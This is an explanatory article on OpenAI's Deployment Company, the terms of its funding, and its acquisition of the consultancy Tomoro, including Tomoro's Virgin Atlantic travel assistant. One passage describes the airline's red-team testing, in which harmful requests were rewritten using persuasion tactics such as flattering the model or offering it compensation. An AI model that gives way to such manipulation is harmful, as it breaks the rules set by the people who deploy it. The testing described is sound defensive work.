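# OpenAI's acquisition of the AI consultancy Tomoro to staff the OpenAI Deployment Company

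## The Deployment Company and its need for engineers

The OpenAI Deployment Company (DeployCo) builds and installs artificial intelligence (AI) systems inside other organisations. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, launched it on 11 May 2026 and owns most of it. The same day, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a London consultancy founded in 2023 that designs and builds AI systems for large companies. DeployCo needed people who could do its work, and the purchase would bring it about 150 of them. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2026) described them as forward deployed engineers and deployment specialists, without giving the number of each. It promised them to the new company "from day one", although the sale still needed regulatory approval and would take some months to close.

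### What a model leaves undone

OpenAI mostly sells access to its models. Customers either give their staff an application such as ChatGPT or connect their own software to a model through a programming interface (an API). OpenAI says more than one million businesses had done one or the other by the time the Deployment Company launched.

A retailer that wants a model to handle refund requests, for example, needs work done that doesn't come with the subscription. The model can read a customer's complaint and write a polite reply without any help, but the retailer's order database holds the records of whether the parcel arrived and what the customer paid, so somebody has to connect the model to it. Somebody also has to set permissions so that the system sees only that customer's orders, and it may need a staff member's approval to refund £300 but not £30. The system has to follow the retailer's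 procedures too, such as how long customers have to return goods, what counts as proof of damage, and when to suspect fraud. Some of these rules are in a manual, and others are known only to experienced staff. Finally, the retailer has to test the system on old cases, keep a record of what it does, and notice when it goes wrong.

Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer at the launch, made the same point more generally in remarks published by the property news site Connect CRE, saying the challenge was to integrate AI into the infrastructure and workflows that companies run on. Brookfield (2026), a Canadian asset manager that agreed to invest $500 million in DeployCo, called the step from pilot projects to company-wide use one of the key bottlenecks. Both companies have a financial interest in this view, since OpenAI sells deployment services and Brookfield has a stake in DeployCo.

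A case from the Spanish bank BBVA gives the claim some support. *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary by 赵 (Zhao) of a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026, reports that BBVA's risk team had spent months trying to build a credit-risk analysis tool on its own. An OpenAI engineer then joined the team and showed it a different way to build the tool, which included using a group of AI agents (systems built on a language model that choose steps and use software tools within set limits) solely to check other agents' output. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%.

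BBVA already had access to the technology but lacked the knowledge to build with it. However, BBVA is a founding partner of DeployCo and has reason to speak well of it. The report also does not explain what "accuracy" measured, and a credit tool that is wrong one time in five still needs people to check its work.

### The forward deployed engineer

The BBVA engineer is a forward deployed engineer (FDE), who works inside a customer's organisation and builds software around that customer's data, tools and processes. The role is most closely linked to Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Its early customers included intelligence agencies, which could hardly send their files to a vendor, so Palantir sent its engineers to them. In *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro*, the analyst firm Constellation Research credits Palantir with popularising the model and attributes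 the recent rush to copy it to immature AI deployments and the difficulty of managing AI agents.

An FDE does little besides write code for a single customer, and the result should be a production system, meaning software that staff or customers rely on every day. The role is easy to confuse with that of a software vendor's support staff, who seldom write code for a single customer. They help customers use a product as it stands by answering questions, tracing faults and passing complaints back to the developers.

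Management consultants also work inside client organisations, sometimes for just as long, but they traditionally sell advice. A consultant might study the retailer's refund desk and recommend that it automate two thirds of the cases, leaving somebody else to build the system. In practice the distinction is blurry, since many large consultancies also employ engineers. Consultants tend to have access to senior management that engineers lack. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, argued in the same July report that AI developers have the technical skill but no direct access to boards and chief executives. OpenAI replied that it regularly discusses AI strategy with company boards.

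An independent integrator such as IBM Consulting can, at least in principle, recommend whichever model suits the job. Constellation Research sees no chance that DeployCo would choose a model from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, even if that model were better. But OpenAI says DeployCo's engineers can design systems with its upcoming models in mind, because they work closely with its research and product teams.

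OpenAI already employed FDEs before it set up DeployCo. Arnaud Fournier, DeployCo's chief technology officer, had led a group of more than 100 of them at OpenAI, and some of that group were to move to DeployCo temporarily to help it grow. Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's internal FDE programme, said that a client usually gets a team of one to five FDEs for anything from a few months to several years. The work is slow and labour-intensive, and each engineer can serve very few customers at a time.

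### Owners, partners and money

OpenAI set up DeployCo as a standalone business unit that it majority-owns and controls, and raised money for it from 19 partners. TPG, an American private equity firm, leads the group. Private equity firms buy companies, known as their portfolio companies, try to raise their value and later sell them. Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield are co-lead founding partners. The other founding partners are B Capital, BBVA, Emergence Capital, Goanna, Goldman Sachs, SoftBank Corp., Warburg Pincus and WCAS. Three consulting and integration firms also invested: Capgemini, McKinsey & Company, and Bain & Company, which is separate from Bain Capital. OpenAI's announcement didn't name the other four partners.

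Cooley, the law firm that advised OpenAI, calls the company a "joint venture" in *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro* (2026). The term is accurate in that several parties put in capital, but they are not equal partners, since OpenAI has the final say.

DeployCo started with more than $4 billion of investment, which OpenAI said would go toward expanding operations and acquiring other firms. Tomoro was the first example of this stated plan to buy engineering teams. A week before the launch, *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* (2026), an article on the news site Axios, had reported that the venture might acquire teams of forward deployed engineers.

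The partners bring customers as well as money. OpenAI says that its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and that the consultancies and integrators among them work with many thousands more. Brookfield alone has over 300 operating companies. A staff of 150 is small by comparison. Even if all of them were FDEs, teams of one to five could handle only 30 to 150 projects at once. On an investor call on 8 May, Anuj Ranjan, chief executive of Brookfield Business Corporation (2026), the listed company that leads Brookfield's investment, said that demand for OpenAI's business products far exceeded the ability to deploy them. Ranjan had reason to sound confident because he was explaining a new investment to shareholders, but the staffing and customer figures are consistent with his claim.

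Portfolio companies do not have to use DeployCo. David Trujillo, a partner at TPG, told Bloomberg Television that the arrangement is non-exclusive and that companies may work with other AI providers, according to Private Equity Wire's *TPG frames OpenAI partnership as standard operating model for PE firm*. His account differs from that of the technology site The Next Web, which described the customer base as "captive" in *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026). Even without an exclusive agreement, an owner can still pressure a company it controls to use DeployCo.

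### Terms that OpenAI did not announce

The details given so far about DeployCo's ownership and funding come from OpenAI or from its partners and advisers. The best-known figures about the deal come from journalists, who relied largely on unnamed sources. They reported a valuation, the size of OpenAI's own contribution and a guaranteed return, none of which OpenAI included in its announcement.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026), published on 16 March while the parties were still negotiating, gave a pre-money valuation (the company's agreed value before new investment) of roughly $10 billion. Axios repeated that figure at the launch in *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion*, whose headline figure adds the $4 billion of new money. On ordinary share terms, $4 billion would buy about 29% of a $14 billion company, which is consistent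 with OpenAI keeping a majority. The valuation is strikingly high for a business that had not yet opened, but investors who also receive a guaranteed return have less reason to argue about the price.

OpenAI itself has committed up to $1.5 billion. Quartz, a business news site, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI would invest $500 million in equity at first, with an option to add $1 billion later. The initial investment would only match Brookfield's. OpenAI would keep control through super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones.

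The guaranteed return is the most unusual term. Vinn and Hu reported for Reuters in March that OpenAI was offering private equity firms preferred equity with a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5%. Holders of preferred equity are paid before ordinary shareholders. The offer also included early access to new models. Anthropic was courting buyout firms for a similar venture at the time but offered no such guarantee.

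At least two private equity firms turned down both ventures, and one of them, the software investor Thoma Bravo, doubted their long-term profits. Other investors pointed out that large firms could already deal directly with OpenAI and Anthropic without putting in any capital. The Next Web noted in *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo* that OpenAI had raised $110 billion in February, and concluded that it wanted access to the investors' portfolio companies more than it wanted their $4 billion. On this reading, OpenAI offered the guarantee in return for introductions to those companies.

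The firmest evidence that the guarantee exists comes from an investor, Brookfield Business Corporation. In its *Q2 2026 Results Conference Call & Webcast* (2026), chief financial officer Jaspreet Dehl told analysts on 31 July that the company had "a guaranteed return within our targeted range of returns". Dehl did not confirm the 17.5% figure or explain how the return accumulates. TPG declined to comment on the guarantee.

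That second omission leaves the guaranteed return uncertain by billions of dollars. Reuters reported a minimum return without giving a period. Axios wrote that backers could leave after five years with "a 17.5% gain", which a reader could take as the total. Quartz and The Next Web both described an annual return over five years. If the guarantee covers the full $4 billion, the possible readings are as follows.

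| Reading of "17.5%" | Calculation | Investors receive in total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, over the whole five years | $4bn × 1.175 | $4.7bn | $0.7bn |
| Each year, simple | $4bn × (1 + 5 × 0.175) | $7.5bn | $3.5bn |
| Each year, compounded | $4bn × 1.175⁵ | about $9.0bn | about $5.0bn |

None of the parties has disclosed the method, but Brookfield's remarks make the lowest figure unlikely. Ranjan said in May that the investment, which Brookfield had structured as a preferred instrument, would earn more than the company's 15% target. Firms normally state such targets as yearly rates, and a single gain of 17.5% over five years is only 3.3% a year.

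It is harder to tell whether the guaranteed return is simple or compound. A simple return paid only at the end would be worth about 13.4% a year, which also falls short of Brookfield's target, while yearly cash payments or compounding would beat it. But Ranjan may have been counting on profits above the guaranteed minimum, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

The guarantee sets a minimum return. According to The Next Web, OpenAI covers the shortfall if the venture underperforms, so it would not necessarily have to pay the full totals in the table. If the investors' stake were worth $6 billion after five years, OpenAI would owe them $1.5 billion under a simple return or about $3 billion under a compounded one. If the stake were worth $10 billion, OpenAI would owe nothing.

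Axios reported that the investors' profits are also capped, but it had not learned at what level. Ranjan nonetheless spoke of "meaningful upside", so the cap is presumably well above the floor, at least for Brookfield. Profits above the cap would go to the other shareholders, chiefly OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's worry that the financial backers would take an outsized share if DeployCo succeeded spectacularly. The site's other concern is more persuasive, that a fixed return backed by OpenAI looks a lot like debt and may eventually draw the attention of accounting and securities regulators.

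The guarantee adds to DeployCo's need for engineers. A source familiar with OpenAI's plans told Vinn and Hu that the venture would earn money from implementation fees, a share of revenue from the products it builds and deploys, and part-ownership of new products. All three depend on having people to do the building. A simple 17.5% on $4 billion comes to $700 million a year. To cover that from fees alone, a staff of 150 would each have to bring in about $4.7 million a year on top of their salaries. DeployCo could also meet the guarantee by growing in value, but it could not do so for long with 150 people. In July it agreed to buy a second firm, the applied-AI company Northslope, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*. Northslope's staff brought the number of FDEs to several hundred.

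## Tomoro from 2023 to early 2026 in its records and announcements

Tomoro was about two and a half years old when OpenAI agreed to buy it. Most public information about those years comes from the firm's announcements, which trade publications reprinted or reworded. Some of the rewording introduced mistakes. By the time of the sale, articles disagreed about which city the firm came from, whether it had raised money from investors, and in which year it had grown rapidly.

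### Founders from Accenture

Ed Broussard, a Scottish entrepreneur, has been Tomoro's managing director from the start. He previously co-founded Mudano, a data and AI consultancy for financial services companies, which the consulting group Accenture bought in 2020 for an undisclosed sum. According to *Ed Broussard*, his profile in the online staff directory The Org, he headed Accenture's data and AI business for UK financial services until July 2023.

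Tomoro AI Ltd was incorporated three months later, on 13 October 2023. Its entry in the UK company register, Companies House's *TOMORO AI LTD*, lists it as a private limited company with its registered office in a WeWork building on St Katharine's Way in London.

Tomoro had seven co-founders. Ash Garner, a director, had been Accenture's generative AI lead for banking until September 2023, according to The Org's *Ash Garner*. Albert Phelps became director of research and development, the title given in Asia Tech x Singapore's conference profile, *Albert Phelps*. The Next Web's *OpenAI just acquired the consulting firm it was born alongside* lists four others, Rishabh Sagar, Chris Spencer, Chloe Kelleher and Sandi Chanda, without their roles.

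Broussard started Tomoro with long-term colleagues and other former Accenture staff, according to *UK-based AI consultancy Tomoro launches with bold ambitions in Australia* (2025), an article for the Australian consulting trade. The article's description of the firm as "established out of Accenture" therefore seems to refer to the founders' background rather than to a spin-off in which Accenture kept an interest.

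Tomoro launched publicly in the week of 20 November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Tomoro advertised its link with OpenAI despite the awkward timing. It also named its first client, PremFina, a premium finance company, which lends people the money to pay for insurance in instalments. The Next Web's *These AI agents could cut your workweek to just 3 days* (2023) incorrectly calls it an insurance firm. PremFina's chief technology officer, Tony Livesey, told Silicon Scotland that the company already used AI and wanted somebody with hands-on expertise to take it further. He didn't describe a project, and PremFina is missing from the client lists that Tomoro gave out in 2025.

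### The three-day week

Tomoro's stated mission was to cut the working week to three days within five years. It planned to do this with AI agents, which Broussard called "synthetic employees". He said they would work alongside real people and could reason, add to their knowledge, adapt their tone and solve problems. He contrasted them with simple automation of repetitive tasks. Tomoro said it did not intend to replace anyone's job.

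Going from five days to three cuts working hours by 40%, the figure Tomoro gave for 2029. To produce as much as before, a company would need about two thirds more output from each hour of work. Tomoro spoke of a much larger gain, raising workplace efficiency by up to eight times. If that means output per hour, staff on a three-day week could produce nearly five times as much as they did in five days. Tomoro did not explain how it would measure efficiency or how it arrived at the figure of eight.

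Even a large gain in productivity would not shorten the week by itself. In 2024 Tomoro added that employees would lose no income, but a consultancy does not control their pay or hours. A client whose staff finish their work by Wednesday evening can give them Thursday and Friday off, give them more work, or employ fewer people.

Tomoro's target date for a three-day week has slipped by about a year. At its launch in November 2023, the firm gave itself five years, until November 2028. When it opened in Australia in December 2025, it promised a three-day week within four years, by the end of 2029. At that point, two years after the launch, Tomoro had not named a client that had shortened its week.

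Some of the firm's later descriptions of itself also omit the goal. *Tomoro AI*, a 2026 company profile on an events site, lists better efficiency, lower costs and "measurable business value" as benefits for clients. In its statement on the sale to OpenAI, published by FutureScot in May 2026, Tomoro said it was created to build "a more human-aligned future of work" but did not mention a number of days.

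### In alliance with OpenAI

From its first week, Tomoro said that it worked "in alliance with" OpenAI, often capitalizing "Alliance". The phrase suggests a closer relationship than that of a supplier and its customer. The Next Web's 2026 headline went further, saying that OpenAI "was born alongside" the consultancy, although OpenAI dates from 2015. The same article says that the founders set Tomoro up as an OpenAI-aligned consultancy from the beginning, which fairly describes its business but not its ownership.

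OpenAI executives confirmed that the two firms worked together. Oliver Jay, its managing director for international business, said in 2025 that OpenAI had worked closely with Tomoro in Europe and the US to put its models into companies' applications, a statement TechNode Global also carried in its report on Tomoro's Singapore office. When Tomoro opened in Australia, Andy Brown, who leads OpenAI's sales efforts in Asia-Pacific, made a similar statement about major clients in Europe and Singapore. By then Tomoro was calling itself an OpenAI services partner. In practice, OpenAI supplied the models, Tomoro built systems on them for clients, and each publicly recommended the other.

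OpenAI also uses the word "alliance" for other firms. In its launch announcement for the Deployment Company, it mentions "Frontier Alliance partners" and an "Alliance partner ecosystem" that helps businesses adopt AI. A consultancy can evidently belong to an OpenAI alliance without OpenAI owning any of it.

The alliance was not exclusive, at least on Tomoro's side. Tomoro describes itself on the jobs site Built In Boston (*Tomoro*) as working "in Alliance with OpenAI (and others)". By May 2024 it had also announced a partnership with Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI models. Neither OpenAI nor Tomoro has published the alliance's commercial terms, such as whether OpenAI sent clients to Tomoro, paid it for bringing in business, or gave it early access to models. Those terms would show how independent Tomoro was when it advised a client on which model to use.

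There is no sign that OpenAI held shares in Tomoro before the purchase. OpenAI did not mention an existing stake when it announced its agreement to acquire the firm, and neither did Travers Smith, the law firm that advised Tomoro on the sale. This is only modest evidence, because press releases don't have to list shareholders. Companies House filings are better evidence, because a British company has to name its first shareholders when it registers and report later changes. These filings are free to read, though the overview page of a company's entry doesn't list its owners.

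Travers Smith's team included two lawyers who advised on share option schemes, which let people, usually employees, buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. Some of Tomoro's staff therefore probably stood to gain from the sale along with the founders. This doesn't rule out outside investors, because start-ups that have them use such schemes too.

None of the announcements mentions an investor, and a consultancy can often do without one. It doesn't need to spend years developing a product before it can sell anything. Its main cost is salaries, and clients start paying within months. Broussard had also sold a company three years earlier. Most likely, the founders and staff owned Tomoro and fees paid for most of its growth.

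### £4 million for Edinburgh

However, in one sentence of its 2025 report on the Singapore office, FutureScot wrote that Tomoro had "raised £4 million investment" the previous May to build an AI team in Edinburgh. If that were true, Tomoro would have had outside backers.

The original announcement describes the £4 million as money Tomoro would spend. In *Tomoro AI to Invest £4 Million in Creating 20 Jobs in Edinburgh*, ScotlandIS, the trade body for Scotland's technology industry, reported a plan to hire 20 people over 12 months, from graduates to experienced engineers, on salaries of up to £135,000. Turner, in *Edinburgh-based Scale-up Tomoro AI Launches Singapore HQ*, also treats the £4 million as an investment by Tomoro. Turner's article and FutureScot's share much of their wording and evidently come from the same press release, so FutureScot probably misread "investment" as money Tomoro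 had received.

The £4 million makes sense as a hiring budget. Twenty people on the top salary would cost £2.7 million a year before employer's taxes, pensions and office space. Most would have earned less, so the money could have funded the team for well over a year.

Tomoro made a larger promise in late 2025, when Richard Lochhead, then Scotland's business minister, opened its new office in Fountainbridge, Edinburgh. Turner's *Tomoro Opens New Edinburgh Site With £10m Growth Commitment* reports that the firm would invest a further £10 million over three years and more than double its headcount. It is unclear whether that meant the whole firm or only the Scottish team, because ScotlandIS's *Rapidly-expanding Scottish AI firm pledges £10 million to fostering homegrown talent* reports that Broussard promised to double "the firm's headcount" but says the money would expand the Scottish team.

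The earlier plan came to £200,000 per new job. At that rate, £10 million would pay for 50 jobs, but doubling the firm, which by then had more than 100 people, would require more than 100 new jobs. Either the pledge was about the Scottish team, or Tomoro expected most of the new staff to cover their own cost through fees.

Tomoro did not say how many of its people worked in Scotland when it made the two promises or afterwards, so it is hard to check whether it kept either. Broussard said in 2025 that growth in Scotland had been a core part of the firm's expansion, which suggests that it did hire there, but he didn't say whether it had filled all 20 posts. The second pledge covers three years, ending in late 2028. If the sale has gone through by then, OpenAI will decide whether to meet it.

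### Edinburgh or London

The Scottish promises help explain why many articles call Tomoro an Edinburgh company. Greenberg says in *OpenAI Acquires Scottish AI Firm Tomoro in $4bn Deployment Drive* that it was founded there. The Next Web's report on the sale calls it "Edinburgh-based" in one place and "Edinburgh and London-based" in another.

The early records suggest that Tomoro was based in London. A registered office is only a legal address, and staff may work elsewhere, but Tomoro's company number also lacks the "SC" prefix that marks companies registered in Scotland. At its launch, Tomoro said it had its headquarters in London and "a presence" in Edinburgh and Manchester. Six months later, when he announced the Edinburgh jobs, Broussard said the firm was already working on ambitious projects "from our London office".

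Edinburgh became more important to Tomoro over time. By mid-2025, Turner was describing the leadership as split between Edinburgh and London, and The Org lists Broussard in Edinburgh and Garner in London. Broussard's ties to Edinburgh predate Tomoro, as he set up a research and development department there for Mudano in 2018. He also sits on the board of The Data Lab, the Scottish innovation centre whose chairman publicly welcomed the 2024 hiring plan.

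Tomoro started as a London company with a Scottish founder and had two British bases by 2025. In its later years it can fairly be called "Edinburgh-based" if that doesn't exclude London, but it wasn't "founded in Edinburgh", since the legal company and its first headquarters were in London. Later lists of its offices no longer include Manchester.

### Singapore and Australia

Tomoro opened its first overseas office, in Singapore, around the start of June 2025 as its Asia-Pacific headquarters. Phelps moved from Britain to run it, and the firm planned to hire more than 30 engineers, designers and researchers there within a year. Tomoro announced the office in a press release, which the Singapore Economic Development Board, the government agency that tries to attract foreign companies, published on its website.

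Tomoro had also expanded to Sydney and Melbourne by December 2025. Dan Edgar, previously Accenture's data and AI lead for banking in Australia, took charge of the team, which Tomoro expected to reach 40 to 50 people within 12 months. Tomoro said that an airline and a telecoms company in the region had already hired it, but did not name them.

Together, the two plans included at least 70 new jobs at a firm of just over 100 people. OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro before either plan's year was over, and Tomoro did not publish headcounts for individual offices.

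### How many people, and when

Tomoro did not announce its total headcount in its first two years. The Org's profile of Garner gives an undated range of 11 to 50 employees for the firm. The figure "more than 100" appeared in late 2025. The only exact number, 119, comes from job listings on Built In Boston in March 2026 and on Built In Sydney's *Tomoro* page in June. That figure was plainly out of date by June, since OpenAI had put the team at about 150 a month earlier, and it may already have been out of date in March.

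| Date | Staff | Offices | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | No figure | London (headquarters), Edinburgh, Manchester | Silicon Scotland |
| May 2024 | No figure; 20 Edinburgh hires planned | London, Edinburgh | ScotlandIS |
| About June 2025 | Four times the level of May 2024 | London, Edinburgh, Singapore | Turner |
| December 2025 | More than 100 | London, Edinburgh, Singapore, Sydney, Melbourne | *UK-based AI consultancy Tomoro launches with bold ambitions in Australia* |
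| March 2026 | 119 | No full list | Built In Boston |
| May 2026 | About 150 | No full list | OpenAI |

Tomoro's best-known claim about itself is that its headcount grew fourfold, as shown in the third row, and its monthly revenue more than tenfold. Both figures first appeared in the Singapore announcement, where they covered the 12 months after May 2024. Around six months later, at the opening of the Fountainbridge office, the same figures were given for "the last year". In May 2026 The Next Web wrote that Tomoro had quadrupled its headcount "in the 12 months before the acquisition", and repeated the tenfold rise in revenue without dating it.

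Tomoro's headcount is unlikely to have quadrupled two years in a row. If Tomoro had 150 people in May 2026 after quadrupling in a year, it had about 38 in May 2025. If it had also quadrupled the year before, it had nine or ten in May 2024. Seven of those would have been the co-founders, leaving two or three employees at a firm that had just announced a partnership with Nvidia and was about to recruit 20 people in Edinburgh. If revenue had also grown tenfold in both years, it would have grown a hundredfold in total.

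The recent headcounts also suggest slower growth. Tomoro grew from just over 100 people in December 2025 to about 150 in May 2026, an increase of at most 50% in five months. At that pace, a firm would grow to a little over two and a half times its size in a year, not four times. The simplest explanation is that journalists kept reusing a statistic from the Singapore press release after its dates had been dropped. The fourfold figure is best read as a claim about May 2024 to May 2025 only.

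The claim that staff quadrupled that year is believable. Tomoro probably had no more than about 100 people in mid-2025, so it would have started with 25 or fewer, which fits The Org's headcount range. The 20 planned hires in Edinburgh alone would have nearly doubled a firm of that size.

The revenue half of the claim is much less informative. Broussard also described it as "1000% monthly revenue growth", which strictly means eleven times the starting level and so agrees with "more than 10x". But Tomoro did not give the starting level, and growth from £50,000 a month to just over £500,000 would fit "more than 10x" as well as growth from £200,000 to just over £2 million. In May 2024 Tomoro had been open to clients for about six months, when one or two contracts can multiply a month's income. Revenue also grew two and a half times as much as headcount, which would be surprising in an established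 consultancy but not in a new one whose first staff had yet to fill their time with paid work.

Tomoro's filed accounts are of limited use for checking this claim. According to Companies House, its first accounts were to run from its incorporation to 5 April 2025 and were due by 13 July 2025. They cover almost 18 months as a single period, so they cannot be used to compare individual months. British law also lets small companies omit the profit-and-loss account from their public filing, and if Tomoro did this, the accounts would contain no revenue figure. They must state the average number of employees, which provides a rough check on headcount. Unless Tomoro has changed its accounting date, its next accounts will cover the year to 5 April 2026 and are due by 5 January 2027. They would be the first to cover a period in which it had offices abroad.

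## What Tomoro built for its clients and what the results show

Tomoro's rapid growth shows that large companies were willing to hire it, but not how well the systems it built worked. The best-documented system is the Virgin Atlantic Concierge, an AI travel assistant on the airline's websites, because people at both companies have spoken about it publicly. For most of Tomoro's other clients, announcements and news reports give little more than the company's name.

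### The Virgin Atlantic Concierge

The Concierge suggests flights and package holidays, and answers questions about the airline's services and its loyalty scheme, Flying Club. Customers can type, talk or tap options. In the screenshots Virgin Atlantic published, it answers a question about the baggage allowance for infants, suggests a flight to suit a customer's preferences, and offers a holiday in the Maldives for an anniversary.

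The airline announced a "full rollout" on its flight and holiday websites, which implies that some customers could use the Concierge earlier. The announcement is undated, but Thompson's *Virgin Atlantic launches the future of travel planning* (2025) reprinted it on 10 December 2025, so the full release probably came on that day or shortly before. According to Travelpress' *Virgin Atlantic unveils new travel planning Concierge*, no other European airline had yet used OpenAI's advanced voice models through its API.

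Mark O'Neill, who manages AI software engineering at Virgin Atlantic, described how the airline built its system at a London event run by the monitoring software company Datadog in March 2026. Computer Weekly's *How safer AI applications could be built* (2026) reports that the airline added its own instructions to OpenAI's models and connected them to a database for answering common questions. O'Neill said the airline did not necessarily have the skills to build the system alone, so it brought in outside experts who could explain how to make it safe and secure.

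The article calls these experts "TomorrowAI" and describes them as OpenAI's consultancy arm. The name is apparently a mistake for Tomoro. OpenAI had not yet agreed to buy Tomoro when O'Neill spoke, but a client could easily have thought Tomoro was part of OpenAI. Sam Netherwood, Tomoro's head of design, told the technology site The Register that Virgin Atlantic already had an agreement with OpenAI when it hired Tomoro, and that Tomoro's closeness to OpenAI helped bring the project together. Briefly's *Virgin Airways AI travel bot* summarises the interview.

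Accounts differ on how much of the Concierge was Tomoro's work. Netherwood said in the airline's announcement that Tomoro had designed and built it with Virgin Atlantic. AI Magazine (2026) describes a narrower job, adapting the airline's style of service for a chatbot. The programme note for O'Neill's talk, Datadog's *Building a Brand-Safe AI Concierge at Virgin Atlantic*, credits the airline's digital engineering team with building the assistant from scratch and doesn't mention Tomoro in its account of the work. Most likely the two teams worked together, as forward deployed engineers and their clients usually do, and each described the project from its own perspective.

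### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Suppose a customer turns on the microphone and asks for a flight from London to New York on the second Friday in March. The website records the speech and sends it to OpenAI's models. *How Virgin Atlantic uses AI to enhance every step of travel* (OpenAI, 2025) confirms that the Concierge uses OpenAI's real-time voice API, which lets people hold spoken conversations with a model.

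Developers generally build such systems in one of two ways. In a speech-to-speech system, a single model takes in sound and produces sound, which keeps pauses short and can preserve some of the speaker's tone. In a chained system, one model turns the speech into text, a second writes a reply, and a third reads it aloud. The extra steps take time, but the developer can use a more capable text model to write the reply.

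Tomoro's first version was a trial that took about six weeks and used OpenAI's speech-to-speech model. Netherwood liked how quick and natural it sounded but said there were still "question marks around the intelligence of that model". Briefly also reports that spoken questions take longer than typed ones because the Concierge has to convert them to text first, which suggests a chained system. Tomoro may have changed the design after the trial, or the finished service may use both methods.

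Either way, a language model can't answer the question about New York from its training, because fares and seat availability change all the time. It needs a tool, which here means ordinary software that the model can call. The model produces a short structured message with the tool's name (flight search, say) and the search details (London, New York and the date). If the customer hasn't given a date, the model should ask for one instead. The surrounding software checks the message, runs the search in the airline's systems and passes the list of flights back to the model.

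This is how tool use generally works, but the details may differ in the Concierge. According to the published accounts, it has access to tools and to the airline's APIs, and it can look up flights by destination and date. For a question about baggage, the software instead searches the database for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation.

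The model then writes its answer from the search results, and the customer hears or reads it. The answer can still misstate a correct list of flights or include a baggage rule that the retrieved passage doesn't contain.

Oliver Byers, Virgin Atlantic's chief financial officer, told OpenAI that the Concierge hands complex or sensitive cases to staff. He did not say how the system recognises these cases, or whether the employee receives a record of the conversation so that the customer doesn't have to start again. Datadog's software records the whole exchange, from the website to each call to OpenAI's models, and the airline uses these records to monitor the service and evaluate its answers.

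### A deliberately limited assistant

Published accounts disagree on whether the Concierge can book the flight it finds. According to Briefly, it uses the airline's APIs to complete bookings. O'Neill said it supports only "read-only operations", meaning it can look up information but not change anything. Computer Weekly reports that it can't carry out transactions, alter bookings or update account details.

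O'Neill is the better source because he helped to build the system, while Briefly condensed someone else's interview. Choi (2026), a second person who heard O'Neill's talk, also supports his version, noting in *Datadog Summit London 2026* that the airline's priorities were no personal data, no logged-in customers and read-only operation. So customers had to complete their bookings elsewhere, at least until March 2026.

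The Concierge also has no access to customers' accounts and no memory linked to their identity, so returning customers would have to explain their needs again. The airline says in its announcement that the Concierge "learns traveller preferences", which can only mean preferences that a customer mentions during the conversation.

These limits make the Concierge safer, because a mistake may mislead a customer but can't cancel a ticket or reveal another passenger's address. The limits also made the Concierge easier to build, since it did not need the account access or approval rules of a system that handles refunds.

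The Concierge could still give wrong answers or use an off-brand tone, and O'Neill counted both among the airline's main worries, along with leaks of personal data. According to Choi, the airline's team tested for bad behaviour by collecting harmful requests and rewriting them using known persuasion methods, such as flattering the model or offering it compensation. This produced more than 1,000 prompts, and the team checked whether the Concierge's replies stayed within the rules. O'Neill also advised companies to have somebody independent do the evaluation. Neither account of his talk gives the share of prompts that the Concierge handled correctly.

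Figures on how well it serves ordinary customers are also missing. Byers said the airline tracks engagement, satisfaction and revenue, and judges large projects by outcomes such as shorter waits at its customer centre and more customers solving problems themselves. He gave no results, but he may have had few at the time, since OpenAI published the interview on 8 December 2025, around the time of the full release.

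By the following May, the airline was publishing figures for another OpenAI product, the coding tool Codex. OpenAI's *How Virgin Atlantic ships faster with Codex* (2026) reports that Codex cut the time needed to restructure old software from two weeks to 30 minutes. By then, the Concierge had been available to every customer for five months. In June, London Tech Week's *The World of Virgin Atlantic in Your Pocket* (2026) announced a talk on extending it to the whole journey, "from inspiration to arrival home". This suggests that the airline did not consider the Concierge a failure, but it may have decided to expand the service before knowing whether it saved money.

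### Supercell and the 110 million users

In a mid-2025 press release about its Singapore office, Tomoro cited "launching an AI support agent to 110 million users in 12 weeks" as an example of its speed. Tomoro did not name the client in the release, but it was almost certainly Supercell, the Finnish developer of Clash of Clans and Brawl Stars. ScotlandIS's list of Tomoro's projects includes support agents inside Supercell's games for "hundreds of millions of users", and none of Tomoro's other known projects is close to that size.

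The 12 weeks are the time Tomoro took to build and launch the agent. "Launching to" 110 million users probably means that this many players could open the agent from within their game, not that they all used it. Databricks' *Building Data Platforms for 300M Players* puts Supercell's audience at about 300 million players a month, so the agent may have been available in only some of its games at first.

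Most players don't contact support in a given month. *The Last Moat*, an unsigned presentation headed "Tomoro × Supercell", reports 40,000 support requests a day across five games, or about 1.2 million a month. Even if each request came from a different player, that would be about 1% of 110 million players. *The Source*, another unsigned presentation with the same heading, counts 70,000 player messages a day, which is compatible with the first figure if some players write more than once about the same problem.

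An agent can also answer a request without solving the problem. A player who paid for an item that never arrived may get a polite, immediate reply explaining how purchases work and still not have the item. The number of problems solved is therefore even smaller than the number of people who used the agent, and it is the figure that matters most to players.

Suppliers have published all these kinds of figures for other customer-service agents. OpenAI's *How avatarin built a 24/7 retail agent with GPT‑Realtime* (2026) covers a voice agent that advised shoppers at a Japanese appliance retailer. OpenAI has also reported results for CareX, a support system at the telecoms company Circles. Microsoft's *How Azure AI helped Air India reinvent customer service* describes an airline assistant that also takes questions about booking changes and refunds.

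| System | Published figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomoro's support agent | 110 million users | People who could use it | Tomoro |
| avatarin's shopping agent | 30,000 shoppers in two weeks | People who used it | OpenAI |
| avatarin's shopping agent | 92% positive | Opinions of users who answered a survey | OpenAI |
| Air India's assistant | About 40,000 queries a day | Questions it handled | Microsoft |
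| Air India's assistant | 97% success rate | Conversations counted as successful | Microsoft |
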